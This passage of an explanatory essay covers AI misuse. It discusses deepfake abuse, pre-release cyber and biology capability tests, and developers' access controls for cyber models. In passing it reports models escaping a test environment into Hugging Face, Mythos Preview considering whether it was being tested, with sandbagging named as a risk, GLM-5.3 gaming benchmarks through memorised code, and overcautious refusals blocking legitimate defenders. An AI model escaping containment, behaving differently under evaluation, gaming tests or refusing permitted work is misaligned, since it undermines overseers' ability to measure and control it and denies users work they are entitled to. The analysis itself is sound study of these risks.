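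Stability AI took fewer precautions. It had trained Stable Diffusion on images from the web that included pornography and child sexual abuse material, and it did not report testing for this kind of abuse. DreamBooth came out a month after the model's release. This technique could teach the model a particular person's face from three to five photographs. Users had mostly targeted celebrities until then, but now they could target anyone who had a few pictures online. A developer might not have foreseen DreamBooth itself, but the demand for something like it was already clear.

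By September 2023, 34 services offering such images had more than 24 million visitors in a month. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though some concerned other kinds of exploitation, such as guides to grooming children.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that video generators are repeating this history and that developers' choices predictably shape the abuse. They counted how often the ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 appeared in online communities for sexual AI content and in general ones. On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40 percent of the search results in the sexual forums and 16 percent in the general forums. On Civitai, a site for sharing AI models and their outputs, Wan accounted for 94 percent of the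 sexual videos but also 91 percent of the others, so it may have been popular for everything. The counts also cover all sexual content, which the researchers treat as a proxy for content made without consent.

Researchers found stronger evidence in the history of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for the second generation, and Civitai had 186 customised versions of it tagged as sexual, compared with 37,075 of the first generation. Non-sexual versions also fell sharply, from about 76,000 to about 930, according to figures implied by the reported ratios. Sexual versions therefore fell from roughly a third of the total to a sixth, and most of the drop in their number reflects how few people customised the second generation for any purpose. Forum posts suggest that some people abandoned it because it was bad at sexual images, so the filter may have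 reduced both the sexual share and the total. The next generation, SDXL, had the highest sexual share of the three, and Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on adult images.

Developers of video models could have learned from this record. Kamachee and his co-authors read what the ten models' developers had published about safeguards and wrote to each developer, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied with any information.

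| Safeguard against sexual misuse | Models for which developers reported it, out of ten | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 2 | One sentence for Wan 2.x; an unspecified method for CogVideoX |
| Retraining the finished model to suppress the ability or resist tampering | 0 | Nothing |
| Testing what sexual content the model can make | 2 | A passage on Cosmos; an unspecified method for CogVideoX |
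| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | Nothing |
| Forbidding non-consensual sexual images in the licence | 5 | From a single line to two sections |

None of the developers reported testing what their model could do after someone had retrained it for sexual content. Much of the abuse is done with models retrained this way. The most common safeguard was a licence term that is hard to enforce. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, or described them in languages other than English.

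Elon Musk's company xAI had more control over its image tool, Grok, because it ran Grok on its own servers. xAI could have predicted the abuse that followed, because it had deliberately allowed sexual content and the news site 404 Media had reported in 2025 that Grok would undress women in pictures on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, users began doing this in large numbers. One researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in an hour on 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited some of Grok's image features to paying subscribers on 9 January, and the following week it announced a block on undressing real people.

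### Wrong about the harm, the date, the actor or the scale

Forecasters tended to worry about the wrong harm when they assumed that abuse works by deceiving the public. None of the 2018 report's political scenarios involved sexual images. One reason may be that the workshop behind the report drew on experts in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A specialist in domestic abuse or online harassment might have interpreted the Reddit videos differently. Brundage and his co-authors did recommend consulting a wider range of people.

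Forecasts of when misuse would begin have often been too early. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case of attackers using AI when they cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected it to happen within 12 months. They acknowledged that victims can rarely tell whether a person or a program wrote an email, so attackers may have started sooner than anyone could prove. OpenAI did better by giving a condition instead of a date. When it released the full GPT-2, it wrote that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

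Developers can also misjudge who will misuse a model, or never specify who might. Zhang finds that assessments before release routinely describe attackers vaguely, and proposes specifying six characteristics: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details affect which safeguards will work. Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, and small obstacles may deter them. Kamachee and colleagues compare them to casual users of pirated films and music, and cite research in which removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. A group like GTG-1002 has the staff and patience to work around such obstacles.

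Developers have both underestimated and overestimated the scale of misuse. Stability AI prepared for far less sexual abuse than its model made possible, while the influence operations that OpenAI feared have had little visible effect. In May 2024 OpenAI described five such campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and found that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience through its models. Goldstein and his co-authors had already given a likely explanation. A propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way of distributing the text and an audience that believes it. Language models make the text cheap to produce, but they don't give a fake account any followers. Sexual images can do harm without a large audience, because a pupil can humiliate a classmate by sending one picture to a few friends.

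### Correcting course after release

OpenAI has argued that developers don't need to predict each abuse. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes iterative deployment, in which the company releases increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Its experience with GPT-3 partly supports this. OpenAI learned from a small pilot that its limits on length did little, and rewrote its rules as it discovered new kinds of abuse. Medical spam suits this approach because no single advertisement does enormous damage and the company can close the accounts responsible. Even so, OpenAI admitted that it had responded slowly to some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

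Mistakes are much harder to correct after a developer releases open weights. Stability AI could publish a filtered model in November 2022, but it couldn't take back copies of the first one. Testing a hosted version for longer before release, as Kamachee and his co-authors recommend, might have revealed the demand for sexual images, but not necessarily DreamBooth, which worked by altering the model. For this reason, Zhang considers it especially urgent for open-weight developers to think about attackers before release.

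A developer that keeps the weights cannot respond to abuse until it notices it, which it may fail to do, and the early cases may be too severe to serve as a warning. GTG-1002 had already entered some of its victims' systems when Anthropic detected it, and closing the accounts did not recover stolen data. If a model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, the first case could kill thousands of people. The company must also be willing to act. xAI could see the abuse of Grok on its own network and change the model at any time, but it imposed its main restrictions only after users had made millions of sexualised images.

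OpenAI says that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and that it might limit those models to trusted users or release only tools developed with them. To decide which models to restrict in these ways, a developer has to estimate before release how much damage the first few abusers could do.

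## Can tests before release reveal what a model makes possible?

Developers estimate the danger of misuse largely from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. They can't test directly whether strangers will use a model to shut down a hospital, so they give it tasks that an attacker would have to complete along the way and infer the danger from how well it does.

A developer first chooses which harms would justify holding a model back. OpenAI's policy for its most capable models, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger as a model enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier to carry out or much more damaging.

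The developer also needs capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it will apply stronger protections. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could introduce new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them (zero-day exploits). It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

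Testers then build tasks that represent the steps of an attack and try to get the model's best performance, because a poorly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, commits the developer to trying several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working on a task. It also has testers read the records of failed attempts, in case the model failed for a trivial reason. The developer then compares the results with its thresholds and chooses safeguards to match. OpenAI requires safeguards for models that reach its High threshold and stronger ones, starting during development, for models that reach its Critical threshold.

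### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tasks range from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to those that require deep expertise. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. When AISI compared Mythos with a rival model at the end of April, Mythos scored about four points lower than it had in the earlier evaluation, so a gap of that size between two models probably means little.

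Each of these challenges tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of actions on many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. To steal data from a protected internal database, the model has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and move from one machine to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the testers group the steps into nine milestones, supply standard hacking tools and let the model process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

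In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so ten attempts are too few to estimate the model's reliability well. But an attacker doesn't need a reliable tool if failures have no consequences. If each attempt independently had a 30 percent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). On a real network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders.

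A success in a test shows that a model can do something under test conditions, but a failure shows only that this version did not do it with the tools and budget it had. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that involved ordinary computers, so the testers learned little about whether it could attack the equipment itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Mythos was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

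AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it access.

### How new models overtook the forecasts

A developer that waits to test the finished model learns about a danger only after it has paid for the training and wants to start selling. Forecasts could give it more notice. To make them, AISI estimates how long each task in a set of narrower cyber tests would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

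In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI does not know whether the two models began a faster trend or were an isolated jump, and its tasks are now too easy for it to tell. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had set the cap low to keep scores comparable over the years. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can complete. The expert times used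 for comparison are also rough, because AISI measured them for only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Other measurements also show fast progress. The research firm Lyptus estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach the High level, so it did not have to predict which one would.

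Developers may not be aiming for these gains. In a statement quoted by Claw Times, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its cyber skills, and that they had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Chinese company Z.ai said that scaling up the later stages of training improved the cyber skills of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 faster than expected, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

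Neither statement means that the gains were unforeseeable. Repairing a flaw in a program and exploiting it require much of the same understanding of code, so a company that trains a model to program better has good reason to expect it to hack better too. Developers therefore need to run cyber tests on their general models, including those they never intended for security work.

### Why a high score can exaggerate the danger

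AISI's test ranges had no defenders to respond to an attack, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges.

The consulting firm Booz Allen has tested models under more realistic conditions, on a defended company network with intrusion-detection sensors. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Mythos, of the 18 models tested, completed the whole intrusion. When the testers gave it a stolen employee password, it took control of the network on every attempt. This is some evidence that Mythos can cope with defences, but Booz Allen sells a product for stopping AI attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results.

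The same firm found that models detect planted flaws much more easily than real ones. Nearly every model did well when the testers had planted a flaw in software. But when nine models looked for a real flaw in a large software library, all of them scored zero. Booz Allen's report also states that Anthropic's best models did spot the flaw, which makes this result unclear.

Memory may explain part of the gap. Testers often take a well-known open-source program and insert a flaw. A model that saw the original during training can compare the two versions from memory, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that was always there. The security firm Irregular looked for this behaviour in GLM-5.3's answers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular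 examined. In some of those runs, the model had already found the flaw and used its memory only as support, so not all of these successes depended on memory. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

The finding also applies only to the tests with planted flaws. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. These attacks depend less on recognising a particular piece of code. They also test whether a model can put tasks in order and recover from its own mistakes, which tests of single skills miss. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often fail at this even when they do well on individual tasks. For example, in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.3's predecessor showed technical depth comparable to that of leading closed models on limited tasks but completed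 none of the full attacks.

Testers can reduce the role of memory by using flaws that became public after the model's training. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that Astra had already seen the material, so it built a new version of the test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorised from a public disclosure.

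### Why a low score can hide it

Booz Allen gave the 18 models it tested no supporting software, or harness, to measure what each could do alone. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Mythos. When the testers then connected Sonnet 5 to a harness designed for attacks, it rivalled Mythos. Outsiders can build a harness at any time after release, so a developer that tests only the model alone may seriously underestimate what its customers will soon be able to do.

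A change of tools can also overturn the findings of a study of what people achieve with AI. RAND gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges, with help from chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using models that were publicly available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions from the researchers that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge.

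RAND both used newer models and replaced a chatbot with an agent, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left in the target system, which saved time and money. Even so, a developer that had relied on the 2025 result would have been badly wrong within a year.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The blog monkfrom.earth cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts, though this does not prove that it changed its behaviour. Given its record scores, the model is unlikely to have hidden most of its cyber ability, but testers would struggle to detect a model that held back a little. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the risks it is studying.

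### What a laboratory trial found in biology

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, so a tester can measure much of the danger by watching the model. But making a virus requires someone to handle cells and liquids, so the tester has to find out what that person can do with the model's help. Most studies don't include laboratory work and instead ask people to plan an experiment or give the model written questions, on which leading models already outperform experts.

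In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represent how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was a type that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well their safeguards worked.

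Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main outcome. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. AISI's forecasts of cyber skill, by contrast, had been too low. Written tests may overstate a model's value to novices because a novice often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The models frequently recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

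The trial could not rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. When Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

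The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. But it tested models from mid-2025 with novices who had only four hours of training in using them, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. RAND's null result in cyber came from models of the same summer and was obsolete by the following April. Results in biology may change more slowly, because better software does not improve a novice's manual skills, but we can't infer from this trial how much the models of late 2026 would help.

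Laboratory studies are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. A developer that wanted such evidence before every release would have to hold back each model for months. In practice, developers rely on quicker substitutes. Those listed in Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview include expert probing, automated tests and a trial of the model's help with virology protocols.

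### Acting before the evidence is complete

Developers have responded to these gaps by changing what they require before they act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cyber. The company had concluded this the night before, based on expert opinions and a few days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for dangerous actions.

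OpenAI confirmed the suspicion on 1 September. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a file. It had also worked out how an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system could gain full control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

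Even the confirmed verdict required judgement. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the company described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, so it had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere. Proving that Astra fell short of the threshold would have been harder still, because the testers would have had to show that no harness, budget or instruction could enable it to reach that threshold.

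The case for restricting a model on suspicion depends on how much damage each kind of error would do. If treating a dangerous model as safe would do 20 times as much damage as needlessly restricting a safe one, restriction would be the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeded about 5 percent (1 ÷ 21). If it would do only three times as much damage, the chance would have to exceed 25 percent. A model with a low score on an imperfect test could easily still have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, but would less often have a 25 percent chance.

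These ratios are hypothetical, and OpenAI did not publish a probability for Astra. Without one, a developer has wide discretion over when to say it "cannot rule out" a danger. It can almost never rule one out completely, so it could use the phrase to justify restricting any strong model, or avoid the phrase when a rival is about to launch. Announcing that a model may be dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and academics suspected that motive in the case of GPT-2. OpenAI said it would let government agencies and outside safety organisations test Astra, which gives others some chance to check its judgement.

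Unnecessary caution also harms people. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and warned customers that the model's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

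## How can a developer restrict access, and where do restrictions fail?

A developer can restrict a model by judging the people who ask for access, the requests they type, or both. Judging requests alone is hard in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might want to repair the program or break into it. Judging people alone is risky because an approved customer may be dishonest or lose control of an account. Developers therefore combine several controls.

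| Control | What it checks | Whom it stops | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation-only partner list | Whether the developer has chosen the organisation | Nearly everyone else | Most defenders get nothing |
| Identity check | Who holds the account | People who need to stay anonymous, and banned users who try to return | Loss of privacy, and sometimes a wrongful rejection |
| Tiers of permission | Whether the user's work needs a riskier ability | Approved users who want more than their work requires | A separate application for each tier |
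| Classifier | What a request or an answer contains | Careless and unskilled attackers | Blocks on legitimate work |
| Routing to a weaker model | The same as a classifier | The same people, who still get weaker help | A worse answer |
| Monitoring | Patterns of use over time | Attackers who need many requests | The developer may see confidential work |
| Ban or withdrawal | Evidence that a user broke the rules or should not have had access | Known offenders, until they find another account | Sudden loss of a tool, sometimes by mistake |

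### Partner lists

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose the strictest of these controls. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, plus about 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

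Starting with such organisations makes sense because one repair to widely used software can protect many people who never use the model. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number were 200,000, Anthropic's roughly 200 partners would be 0.1 percent of them. A small security firm with an excellent reason to use the model might never be invited.

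Anthropic said it could not yet open the model to everyone because that would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It said it knew of no developer that had built such safeguards.

### One model in two forms

A week later Anthropic released a model of this class to the public anyway, accepting less precision to do so. The public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, share an underlying model. The trade site VKTR describes access control as the key difference between them. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5 immediately. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic planned a more systematic programme for admitting others.

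Requests to Fable first pass through classifiers, programs that sort text by topic. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the topics they look for: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Fable either refuses a flagged request or hands it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in which case the user sees a message about the switch.

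Routing does less harm than refusal when the classifier flags an honest user by mistake, because a user whom Fable routes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer. An attacker gets an answer too, but Opus 4.8 was already on general sale, so the marginal risk is small. The honest user still loses whatever the better model would have added, which may be little for a routine question but a lot for a difficult security problem, where a defender most needs the better model.

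VKTR reports that Fable's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for people who work in security. If one session in 50 concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, those interruptions would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

Another weakness of the design is that the public product still contains the dangerous ability. Someone who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches the same underlying model that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. Anthropic can fix the classifiers once it learns of the gap, but it has acknowledged that its precautions are imperfect.

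### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began as a pilot in February 2026, let individuals apply through an automated identity check instead of waiting for an invitation. Teams that needed more permissive models had a separate, invitation-only programme. By April, OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that it would be neither practical nor appropriate for the company to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and that it should use objective criteria such as verified identity.

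| Date in 2026 | New model or tier | Who could apply or get access | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Pilot, with GPT-5.3-Codex | Individuals who proved their identity; invited teams | Fewer blocks on security work |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers | Fewer refusals, and help in analysing programs without their source code |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewer refusals; an update in June added skill |
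| 10 August | Daybreak Blue and Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber on Red | Approved individuals and organisations, with separate approval for Red | Extra training in finding and exploiting flaws |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A few Red customers, with the rest to follow within weeks | First of these specialised models at the Critical level |

Google has since adopted a similar arrangement. It offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

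Objective criteria are fairer than a list of favoured companies, and they let a programme grow quickly. But an identity document doesn't show what its holder intends to do. Identity checks deter people who fear prosecution and make it harder for banned users to come back, but they do much less against a criminal with a clean record or a government that can issue its own passports. GTG-1002 only pretended to be a security firm, but a group with that much support could probably register a real one.

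### One request through three tiers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the May version of the programme handled one request. A user wanted a working attack on a flaw in React, software for building websites. The flaw was already public and a repair was available. A defender might run the attack before and after installing the repair to check whether the repair works, but a criminal might use it against websites that had not installed the repair.

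The ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or declined to write the attack and offered substitutes, such as a program that checks whether a website uses an affected version. A defender could use that program to find which sites need the repair, but not to test whether an attack still succeeds after the repair. The middle tier, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, wrote the attack, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions.

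The user then asked the model to run the attack against a live server at a specific address. The middle tier refused and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive tier, prepared the attack for the live address and tried it on the practice server, where it took control and read details of the operating system.

The request did not show that the user owned the live server. OpenAI said it still blocked approved users from attacking other people's systems, but a server's internet address does not show who has permission to test it. So in the top tier, OpenAI has to rely mostly on what it learned about the customer beforehand and what it can observe afterwards.

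### What the extra permission adds

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often its models complied with advanced requests at different access tiers. OpenAI wrote the test, which included requests such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. On Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* notes that the publication could not independently verify the figures.

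Blue removes the safeguards outside the model that screen requests, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. The refusals OpenAI trained into GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 98 percent of these requests on their own. Blue probably makes more difference to everyday defensive work, which this test did not cover. On Red, few refusals remain to stop a dishonest customer. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store to decrypt browser cookies, the small files that can keep someone logged in to a website. The other three configurations refused.

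OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Later versions also received extra training in security work, so someone who defeats the public model's safeguards still gets a less capable model than an approved customer does. Anthropic's two-form design lacks this protection. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. The protection is only partial, because OpenAI also rates Astra at the Critical level.

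Vetting does not prevent accidents, so OpenAI has also had to add controls for honest customers. In the summer of 2026, its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident to teach it to leave alone any system its user had not told it to touch. The model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests a high-risk action, which also gives the company more chances to notice deliberate misuse.

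### Stolen accounts and hidden use

An approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because the model refuses fewer of its requests. From June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a phishing-resistant sign-in method. From September, it required every individual Daybreak user to have a hardware security key, a small device needed to sign in, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. The key doesn't help if the account's owner lends it to someone or decides to attack a company.

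OpenAI depends on monitoring, which works only where it can see what customers do. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, which means OpenAI does not keep their requests. Others reach its models through another company's cloud platform, so OpenAI may know little about who is asking or why. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its permissive models in both situations.

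OpenAI also lets approved security companies build its cyber models into their own products. According to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, these companies do not give their clients direct access to the models. This spreads the benefits to firms that would not be approved themselves, but OpenAI then has to rely on its partners' security.

Monitoring can put researchers' work at risk, because their sessions may contain flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In late October, OpenAI told holders of personal Daybreak Blue accounts that it would use their data to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some account holders feared that they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

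### When defenders get locked out

Many defenders have faced high refusal rates on models from several developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some false alarms are unavoidable when attackers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 people asking for security help is an attacker, and a classifier flags 95 percent of attackers but only 1 percent of everyone else. For every 10,000 people, it would flag about 100 honest users and probably the one attacker. If the developer banned everyone flagged, about 99 percent of those banned would be honest users.

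This is a good reason to relax the filters for people who have passed an identity check. If vetting lowers the share of attackers further, the same filter would cause even more false alarms for each attacker it caught. But vetting is also fallible, and an honest researcher whom OpenAI rejects by mistake has little recourse. OpenAI states on its Daybreak help page that applicants who fail verification can't retry or appeal, and that its support staff can't explain or overturn the result.

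OpenAI also removed Daybreak Blue from individual accounts affected by a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited some users to apply again, without promising to readmit them. The case illustrates that a developer can quickly correct a vetting mistake when it hosts the service, but that customers may lose a tool they depend on through no fault of their own.

According to the help page, the system may still block, slow or reroute requests from approved customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is strongest where those open models are nearly as good as OpenAI's, since a defender with a somewhat restricted frontier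 model may still be better off than an attacker whose model is much weaker.

### Strangers reach Mythos Preview

Anthropic's much smaller partner list failed to keep out unauthorized users on its first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

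The group got in through an outside contractor's systems, not Anthropic's own servers, apparently with some help from someone who worked for the contractor. It guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

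Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's systems or affected Anthropic's core systems. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* also describes the investigation as unfinished.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies. The LLaMA leak supports his general point. Lindner also asserted that China must already have got in, but he offered only the inference that a skilled government could do what a few hobbyists had done. This is plausible, but the hobbyists had a contact inside a contractor, an advantage other intruders might lack.

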